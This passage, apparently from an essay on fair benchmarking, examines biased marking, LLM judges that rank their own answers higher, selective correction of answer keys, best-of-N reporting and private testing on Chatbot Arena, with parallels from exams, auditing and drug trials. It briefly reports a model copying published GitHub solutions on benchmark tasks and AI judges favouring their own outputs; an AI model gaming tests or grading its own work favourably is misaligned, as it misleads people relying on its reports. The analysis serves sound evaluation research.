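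Organisers could also let each developer choose the conditions for its own model. Heres and colleagues similarly suggested that the sponsor of a drug trial ask its competitor to recommend a dose and a titration schedule. This approach makes it harder to deliberately handicap a competitor's product, and it brings the test conditions closer to how customers use the products. It also favours companies that can afford to spend months preparing for a test, so the organisers would need to limit the number of attempts and the amount of computing.

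Dan and colleagues partly followed this approach. Most of the Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while Gemini and the openly available models ran in a basic public one. Kimi K3 still scored 97.5% in the basic scaffold, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra's 96.9% in OpenAI's own, so the difference in scaffolds alone didn't determine the ranking.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its computing resources by first running the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then choosing a lower level that didn't affect the scores. This prevents a slow computer from making a model look incapable, but it also hides differences in cost and speed that matter to customers.

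Restricting internet access involves a similar trade-off. In an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the published solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking access made the test a better measure of programming ability but less like real programming work, in which people look things up all the time.

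None of these rules would have helped with Volkswagen's cars or Meta's experimental model, because the product was different when tested. A tester can deal with that by buying the public version and using it as a customer would. The European Union added road tests to its approval process for new cars in 2017. Road results are harder to repeat because traffic, weather and driving style vary, and portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment. Partly for that reason, the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

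## Marking the answers

Even a fair test given under fair conditions can be marked in a biased way. Essays, medical advice and computer programs are often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, so a marker who wants a particular result can produce it by deciding enough close cases the same way. This can happen even when the marker is trying to be fair.

### One point short of a pass

High-school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations. For much of the 2000s, a student needed at least 55 points out of 100 in each of five core subjects to earn the lowest diploma, and 65 to earn a more prestigious one. Teachers at the student's school marked the papers, though not always the student's own teacher.

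In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined about 1.6 million of these exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. Unusually few scores fell just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and unusually many fell at or just above them. To estimate how many scores teachers had changed, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the rest of the scores and used it to predict how many students should have scored near each pass mark. They then averaged the shortfall below the mark and the surplus above it. By this estimate, teachers had raised the scores on about 6% of all the exams, and on 43.9% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

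Small differences in marking could change a result. In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, so a slightly more generous marker could move a student from 63 to 67.

Honest re-marking does not seem to fully explain the surplus. State guidelines told schools to mark mathematics and science exams a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, and a second marker may find real mistakes. But the rule covered only students who had narrowly failed, so it could not correct mistaken passes. Almost all of the surplus in those subjects was also at exactly 55 and 65, whereas honest re-marking would have spread the new scores more widely. The state marked younger pupils' tests centrally, and Dee and colleagues found no jump at the cutoffs in those scores.

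Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Teachers did not seem to be protecting their schools' ratings or their own pay. They raised 60.0% of near misses before New York introduced two systems for rating schools by their results, and 42.4% afterwards. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses for better results, teachers raised 41.3% of near misses in those schools and 44.2% in the others. A raised score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, probably because some students moved on without learning the basics.

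After newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking. In 2012, some schools also joined a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central locations. The table gives the share of near misses at the 65 mark that teachers raised:

| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, with re-marking | 73.2% | 62.4% |
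| 2011, without re-marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with outside markers in the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

Bad publicity may explain part of the fall in 2011, but it can't easily explain the difference in 2012, when both groups had been exposed to the same publicity and only one had changed its markers. By 2013 every school used outside markers, and the manipulation had disappeared. No school used outside markers while re-marking was still allowed, so Dee and colleagues can't say whether outside markers would have been enough without the ban.

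### Advisers who believed their own figures

A teacher who adds a point to reach 65 presumably knows it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people who may not know that they are biased. In their first experiment, 139 professional auditors read five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. The half who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half who imagined working for an outside investor.

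The difference is modest, and the auditors' own estimates of the correct figures did not differ significantly between the groups. But nobody's income depended on the answers, and the auditors had reason to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment put ordinary volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an invented company and an adviser for each. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers estimated $9.8 million.

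The researchers also asked the advisers how much their role had influenced them. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these amounts explain only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

Some advisers received a fixed fee of $9. The others received $3 plus either a bonus that rose with their client's gains or the chance of more paid work from the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of payment type on the private estimates, but with about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, they could easily have missed one. In a third experiment, however, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. Working for one side was evidently enough to bias people's judgement, even when they would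 earn more by being accurate.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction". Because of it, a grader's sincerity is weak evidence of fairness. An engineer who grades a model's answers after spending months improving it is in much the same position as the advisers, and threatening to punish fraud won't correct a bias that the engineer hasn't noticed.

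### Judges that also supply the training data

Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models. The experts who write example answers for that data may later prefer answers that resemble their own, which would favour the company's customers even if no test questions leaked.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, simulated this with two language models in place of two companies' experts. They chose GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, and had each of them answer the same 10,000 instructions. They then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another copy on Claude's (model B). Both copies answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to each query. The published results contain 803 votes from each judge:

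| Judge | Preferred model A, trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred model B, trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The choice of judge changed the winner. Bansal and Maini converted the votes into ratings like those on Chatbot Arena. Model A led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged, and model B led by 81 points when Claude judged.

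They measured each judge's self-bias as

self-bias = 100 × (votes for its own model − the other judge's votes for that model) / (both judges' votes for that model)

For GPT-4o this is 100 × (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 12.9%, and for Claude it is 100 × (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 10.5%. Both numerators are 93 because each judge cast 803 votes, so if Claude gave model A 93 fewer votes than GPT-4o did, it must have given model B 93 more. Bansal and Maini suggest that the difference between the percentages may reflect differences between the judges, but it arises because the formula divides the same 93-vote disagreement by two different totals.

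The judges disagreed by 11.6 percentage points. With 803 votes from each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5, so their preferences did differ, but the votes don't show which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude favoured its own student model. If model B deserved to win 61% of the time, Claude was fair and GPT-4o was biased. If it deserved to win 55% of the time, each judge leaned about six points towards its own student. Human readers or an unrelated third judge could have helped settle which was true. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports relatively little self-preference in GPT-4o, which slightly supports the first possibility, but it tested models that work with images as well as text.

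The simulation makes it plausible that a company's taste could affect its rankings through the training data it sells, but it can't show how large the effect is in practice. Each simulated company had a single judge, whereas a real company employs many experts whose tastes differ. Models A and B also learned from one supplier each, and a model trained on data from several suppliers would probably pick up less of any one supplier's taste. The simulation included no paying customers, so it doesn't address Bansal and Maini's other concern, that a company might design its test to please clients. They note that they didn't see the effect in Scale AI's rankings at the time. A direct test would check whether Scale AI's customers rank higher on its leaderboard than on comparable independent ones.

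### AI models that grade their own answers

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias was

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

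If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model gets no credit or blame for the quality of its writing. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The smallest bias was 0.32 places, and the largest was 2.94, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grading against a list of specific criteria doesn't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular checks, then compared the verdicts with the real outcomes. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when programs had failed a check, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own about 20 times as often as those by unrelated models. This could be partly because a strong model's rare failures are harder to spot.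 When programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers over 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for how strictly it graded overall. Not every model favored its own answers, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own more strictly than others'. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade Claude's answers on HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4's bias may be larger or smaller than GPT-5's, but if it is similar, a lead of a few points for an OpenAI model would be little evidence that the model is better.

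Some apparent self-preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that when a model can't solve a problem, it may also be unable to judge the answers, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to the methods of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance.

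Guessing can't explain all of the bias in the medical rankings. A judge that ranked answers at random would place each of them near the middle on average. This might explain the bias of the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came near the bottom. But the other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers between fourth and fifth on average, while Sol placed them between first and second. Sol could still be right about some of them. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so their results show how far a model disagrees with other models about its own work, but not which of them a doctor would agree with.

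### Correcting only the errors that hurt

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, but because of mistakes in the answer key, 6 of its correct answers are marked wrong and 4 of its wrong answers are marked correct. Its score is 68. If the developer corrects only the 6 mistakes that lower the score, it rises to 74, which is 4 points too high.

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 − 6 + 4 = 68 |
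| Only the 6 errors that hurt the model | 70 + 4 = 74 |
| All 10 errors | 70 |

All six corrections are accurate, but together they move the score from two points too low to four points too high. The first two bring it to the true figure of 70, and each of the other four raises it further.

A team with limited time could choose to review the failures without any wish to cheat, because it would find more errors per hour that way. Here, 6 of the 32 answers marked wrong are marked incorrectly (19%), compared with only 4 of the 68 marked right (6%).

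The distortion is greater when two models are compared. If a competitor also deserves 70 but scored 68 for the same reasons, the corrected model now leads by six points. Applying the new key to both models helps the competitor only on questions where both lost marks. If there are three such questions, the competitor rises to 71 and still trails by three.

Something like this may happen whenever a strong model disagrees with the answer key. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in physics, the researchers first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several problems. They consulted the experts, found subtle errors in the original solutions, and concluded that Astra had failed only one. The corrections were justified, but nobody has a similar reason to recheck an answer that matches a wrong solution. In a long calculation, a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong result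 by chance. Wrong answers are more likely to pass unnoticed in multiple-choice questions, or in automatic software tests that miss faults.

OpenAI also concentrated on failures when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems on which it has stopped publishing results. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers examined 138 of the problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in nearly 60% of these, but this reveals little about the other 362 problems, and the selection was likely to miss tests that accept bad solutions. However, OpenAI didn't use the findings to raise its own score, and it reported contamination in its own models as well as its competitors'.

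OpenAI later checked SWE-Bench Pro for errors both for and against the models. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that AI agents under human supervision found tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions in 4.1% of the tasks, while human engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4%. Errors that favour the models are therefore common enough to affect a close comparison, and a review can miss half of them.

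### Blinding, outside markers and fixed keys

Hiding names, the usual remedy for favouritism, does little to reduce bias in AI judges. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written the answers to 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges were probably responding to style or to a shared idea of what makes a good answer, both of which remain when names are hidden.

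Hiding the pass mark may work better. Regents markers had a chart that converted points into final scores, so they could work out how many more points a student needed to pass. A marker who couldn't tell whether a paper stood at 64 or 58 would struggle to add only the missing point. Similarly, people who grade a model's answers don't need to know its running total or the score it has to beat.

Outside marking has the best evidence, since manipulation almost vanished in the New York schools that used it. The equivalent for AI judges is to exclude any model from the same company as the one being tested. A large panel also reduces the effect of one judge's bias. If one of eight judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places, the answer's average rank improves by 1.22 / 8, or about 0.15 places. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

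A panel can't correct a preference that all its members share. In the medical rankings, doubling the length of an answer was associated with a 1.31-place improvement, even after Ansari and colleagues controlled for who wrote it and who judged it. Longer answers may be more complete, but padding could also raise a model's rank, whichever company's models did the judging.

Fixing the answer key before anyone runs a model prevents people from choosing corrections after they have seen the scores, but it doesn't remove all discretion. The Regents chemistry exam of June 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, and the number of students at each score still jumped at the pass marks, though less than on similar exams with written answers. Fixing the key also leaves any mistakes in place, which can be a serious problem on a heavily filtered test such as Humanity's Last Exam.

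It is also better to decide in advance how to correct the key. Reviewers can compare the key's answer with the model's without knowing which is which, and check passes as well as failures. The organisers can then re-mark every model with the new key and publish both the old and new scores. In the example of 100 questions, checking a random sample of 17 of the 68 passes would miss all four errors almost a third of the time, so it is safer to review every answer on a test of that size.

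## Publishing only the best results

A developer can run a fair test several times, with every answer graded accurately, and still mislead readers by publishing only the highest score. Choosing which results to publish after seeing them is called selective reporting. This is why the best of 20 model versions in the earlier example scored about 35% when each could solve only 30% of the problems. The same calculation applies whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy results.

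### How far the best of several tries overstates ability

Suppose a system takes a test N times, with new questions each time. Each score is its true level plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The highest score falls below a given value only if all N scores do, so the probability of that is the probability for one score raised to the power N. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a single score lies less than z standard deviations above the true level, and φ(z) the height of the bell curve at z. The expected highest score is then

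true level + c × σ, where c = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

The table shows this for a system that can solve 70% of the problems in a field and takes 400-question tests, for which σ is 2.3 points.

| Tries | c | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 71.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.5% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.6% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 75.2% |

The first few tries raise the published score the most. Publishing the best of three raises it more than half as much as publishing the best of ten. The usual error bar doesn't account for this, because it is calculated for a score that wasn't picked from several. With 27 tries, there is about an even chance that the highest score lies outside the range that should contain 95% of scores.

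In practice, a developer usually tries different versions of a model, and some really are better than others. If their true levels have a standard deviation of τ, the gain from picking the highest scorer has two parts:

real improvement = c × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

luck = c × σ² / √(τ² + σ²)

When the versions' true abilities vary as much as the measurement errors, half of the gain in score from picking the best result is real. When they vary three times as much, 90% of it is. A developer that tries ten versions and releases the top scorer therefore helps its customers, but the published score is still too high by the part of the gain that came from luck.

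### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, visitors ask questions and vote between two unnamed models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. Each new entry faces new visitors and new questions, so entering the same model twice gives it two nearly independent tries at a high rating.

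*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million contests between models on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some developers test several unreleased models at once under anonymous labels, see the scores in private and publish only the score they preferred. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased models shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. The start-up Reka had one, and the researchers found none from universities.

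Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. Cohere would benefit if readers trusted the leaderboard less or its rules changed. But most of the votes in the study came from data the site had published, so others can check much of the work.

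The researchers also ran a live test by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four competing models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were consistent with random variation because their error ranges overlapped. That is correct, since only random variation could separate identical copies, but a developer that could hide the lower score would still have moved up four places by luck.

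Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### How many points private testing is worth

The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose variants had an average rating of 1200. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27, so the two can't come from the same assumptions.

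In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's operators objected that the 100-point result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of variance. The simulation also mixed luck with real differences between variants. When they simulated identical models using data from the site, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after each had received 3,000 votes.

When a company tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score, luck raises that score even if the variants are equally good. By a rough calculation, a model with 3,000 votes against equally good opponents has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points in its win rate, or about 6.3 rating points. The best of 50 identical variants would score on average 2.25 standard errors above their true rating, which is 14 points, or slightly less if some votes are ties. With 27 identical variants, luck would add up to 13 points.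 If the variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest score would be about 42 points above the average, with less than 4 of those points due to luck.

Large gains from private testing are mostly real, in the sense that voters on LMArena do prefer the chosen version. LMArena argues that finding that version is part of what a benchmark is for. But a developer that can enter only one version has to choose it without knowing which one voters prefer. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with weaker models on average overtook one with stronger models because it could pick the best of several. The ranking was right about the two chosen models but misleading about which developer's models were stronger on average. LMArena's argument also assumes that the developer releases the version it tested, which Meta did not do with the customised Llama 4 Maverick.

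LMArena denied favouring any developer. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow multiple variants, so smaller developers may not have known that they could ask to test more than one.

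### Who received the questions

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data, because the developer can keep the questions that visitors send to any model it runs itself. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Those two, Meta and Anthropic received a combined 62.8%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of all contests, while the highest figure for Reka was 3.3%.

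LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests, far more than the study had implied. The study puts models with downloadable weights at 29.7% and fully open-source models at 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%. The two sides therefore nearly agree on the total and disagree mainly about which models count as open.

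The questions are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from the Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

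| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard but didn't improve its general knowledge. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the result doesn't apply to the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. But that correlation is based on existing models, and training on Arena data could improve a model's results with GPT-4o, which judges the answers on ArenaHard, more than its results with human voters. The experiment shows that Arena data helps on similar questions, but not how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

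The study also criticises how the site retired models. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but its official list of retired models named only 47. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions visitors asked before it was retired, and those questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. In the study's simulation of four models and gradually changing questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

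### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopt one of them in full:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only for released models; developers can still withdraw unreleased ones |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No stated limit |
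| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ranking, without favouring large developers | Partly: released models usually have an equal chance of appearing |
| List every retired model | Yes, since June 2025 |

The fourth change came gradually. In May 2025, LMArena still gave the top ten models three times the normal weight when choosing models for contests. By April 2026, models normally had equal chances of being chosen, although Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still mentioned showing new and leading models more often. The current rules no longer give that example but still allow adjustments.

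LMArena has also added a safeguard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model that first took part anonymously has had its score labeled "preliminary" until it collects enough votes after its release. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the score, but slowly if the old votes still count. A variant that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points too high after 3,000 more. Readers also can't tell from the label how many variants the developer tried.

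### Drug trials that stayed in the drawer

Drug companies can also publish only the best results by withholding whole trials. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In Rosenthal's worst case, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% remain in researchers' drawers.

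Usually nobody can count unpublished studies, but American drug regulation makes it possible. A company has to register every trial it intends to use in an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse the data, and then report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

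| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive. Of the trials in the FDA's files, only 51% were positive. Eleven articles misleadingly highlighted a favourable result that was not the trial's planned main outcome, and nine of them omitted the planned outcome altogether.

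Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, measured as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, nearly a third higher. Missing trials account for about 60% of that increase, since the published trials alone averaged 0.37 in the FDA's figures. The rest came from journal articles that reported larger effects than the FDA's reviews did for the same trials. The drugs still clearly outperformed placebo in the FDA's files, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect.

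Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. The editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the study, pointed out that a third of the trials his journal published in 2003 had negative results, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. So at least one leading journal was willing to publish such results, although its editor had an interest in saying so.

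### Why readers can't treat silence as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to publish bad results voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled but can't lie about its contents. A seller with 100 apples will say so, since buyers pay more for a full box. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better to label it too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and every lower number. In the end, buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty, and every seller with any apples labels the box.

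If everyone knew that each developer had run a certain benchmark exactly once, developers should all end up publishing their scores in the same way. But people don't follow the reasoning that far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that players in laboratory games disclosed favourable information but often withheld less favourable information.

A more basic problem is that the argument requires buyers to notice when something is missing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, but noted that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying what happens when nobody can verify N, but didn't pursue it. Unlike a missing label on a box, a benchmark run that a developer never mentions gives readers no sign that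 anything was left out.

If two developers have equally good models, and one tests its model once while the other tests ten times and publishes the best score, the second score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high. A reader who knew this could subtract 1.54 from the second score and leave the first alone. A reader who knew only that half of all developers publish the best of ten scores might subtract the average, 0.77, from both. The honest developer's model would then look worse than it is, and the other's would still look better than it is. The honest developer can't prove that it ran no other tests, so it has a reason to start running ten.

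People who test in secret may still disclose all their results. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* describes a model in which a researcher has to do more research when nobody can observe their effort, and then disclose all of it. If readers expect ten results, anyone who shows six will appear to be hiding four. The extra research can even benefit society. But full disclosure requires readers to have a good idea of how many results to expect, and in some cases of the same model the researcher withholds evidence.

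Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to see only k of a salesman's N pieces of data, and found that the salesman would show the k most favourable. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a hidden value and 1, 3, 10 or 50 noisy clues about it, and could show a receiver at most one clue in some versions and at most three in others. The receiver then tried to guess the value accurately, while the sender wanted the guess to be high.

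When senders in the experiment had more clues about the hidden value to choose from, they showed better ones. Receivers became more sceptical but still guessed too high. In theory, if the number of clues keeps growing while the number shown stays fixed, the receiver's guess eventually has no correlation with the truth. The senders were more informative than the theory predicted, because a minority refused to show good clues when the hidden value was low. Everyone in the experiment knew how many clues the sender had, but readers of a model launch seldom know how many tests the developer ran, so they may well be misled more.

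Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show a set number of results would do little when they have many more to choose from. If a rule made every developer publish three scores, and each published its best three scores, the best-of-N calculation shows that their average would be accurate for a developer that ran three tests, 1.07 standard deviations too high for one that ran ten, and 1.91 too high for one that ran fifty.

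### Registering tests and keeping every score

Registering tests in advance makes their number public. Before a test begins, the developer records which system it will test, on which benchmark, and which result will count as the main one. A ban on withdrawing scores then ensures that the result appears, whatever it is. The FDA applies both rules to trials used in drug applications, and the 2008 comparison is good evidence that they work. The average effect in the same companies' trials was 0.31 where they had to report everything and 0.41 where they didn't.

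In 2004, an international group of medical journal editors adopted a similar rule, announcing that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many American trials and added a public database of results. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

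| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The exaggeration halved in absolute terms, but because the newer drugs also had smaller effects, it fell only from 32% to 21% of the true figure. It almost disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. For the two newest drugs, the results in journals matched the FDA's files.

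Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. Four drugs are also a small sample. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals still published unregistered trials. The researchers prefer a stricter arrangement called Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally accepts the study before anyone knows the result. By 2021, more than 300 journals offered this, but few leading medical journals did.

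Registration is harder to enforce for AI benchmarks than for drug trials. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients and many doctors, whereas a developer can run a public benchmark on its own computers and register the test only after seeing a good result. Registration therefore works best when an outside organisation holds the questions and has to take part in every run. Arena is already in that position, because every vote passes through its site.

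The site could publish the number of variants each developer tried, even if it kept their scores private, so that readers could estimate how much of a lead might be luck. A limit of three variants, as Singh and colleagues suggest, would help less than it might seem, since the best of three identical models still scores 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. Publishing every score would remove the selection, but developers might then stop testing early versions on the site and lose feedback that can improve their models.

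## When the party examined chooses and pays the examiner

An outside organisation can keep a test's questions secret and record every run, but the company being tested often pays that organisation. Similarly, companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and factories in many places pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Economists call this arrangement "issuer-pays".

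An examiner has a stake in the result when the client can withhold the fee after a bad result or take future business elsewhere. Even an examiner with no product of its own may then want a high score almost as much as the client does. An examiner that earns the same fee whatever it finds, and can't lose the job, gains nothing from a good result.

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by the risk that the borrower won't repay, have long been chosen and paid by the issuers they rate. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) explain that an agency typically got its fee only if the issuer asked it to publish the rating. Agencies had list prices but could renegotiate them with regular customers, and they also sold advice. A few clients brought in most of the work, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of business. In one sample of securities backed by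 subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers), 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

### When a flattering rating pays

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, half of all investments are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability p. An agency studies an investment and reaches the right conclusion with probability e. If it concludes that the investment is bad and says so, the issuer has no reason to buy the report, and the agency earns nothing. If it reports "good" instead, it collects the fee but damages its reputation if the investment later defaults. With ρ as the cost of that damage, inflating the rating pays when

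fee > e × p × ρ

e × p is the chance that the investment really is bad and defaults. If e is 90% and p is 20%, that chance is 18%, so a default has to cost the agency more than 5.6 times its fee to keep it honest. The table also shows a boom, in which p falls to 5%, and a regular client who will bring four more jobs if the rating is good.

| Client | Times | Fees at stake | Chance of default | Reputation cost needed for honesty |
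|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | Ordinary | 1 | 18% | 5.6 fees |
| One job | Boom | 1 | 4.5% | 22 fees |
| Five jobs | Ordinary | 5 | 18% | 28 fees |
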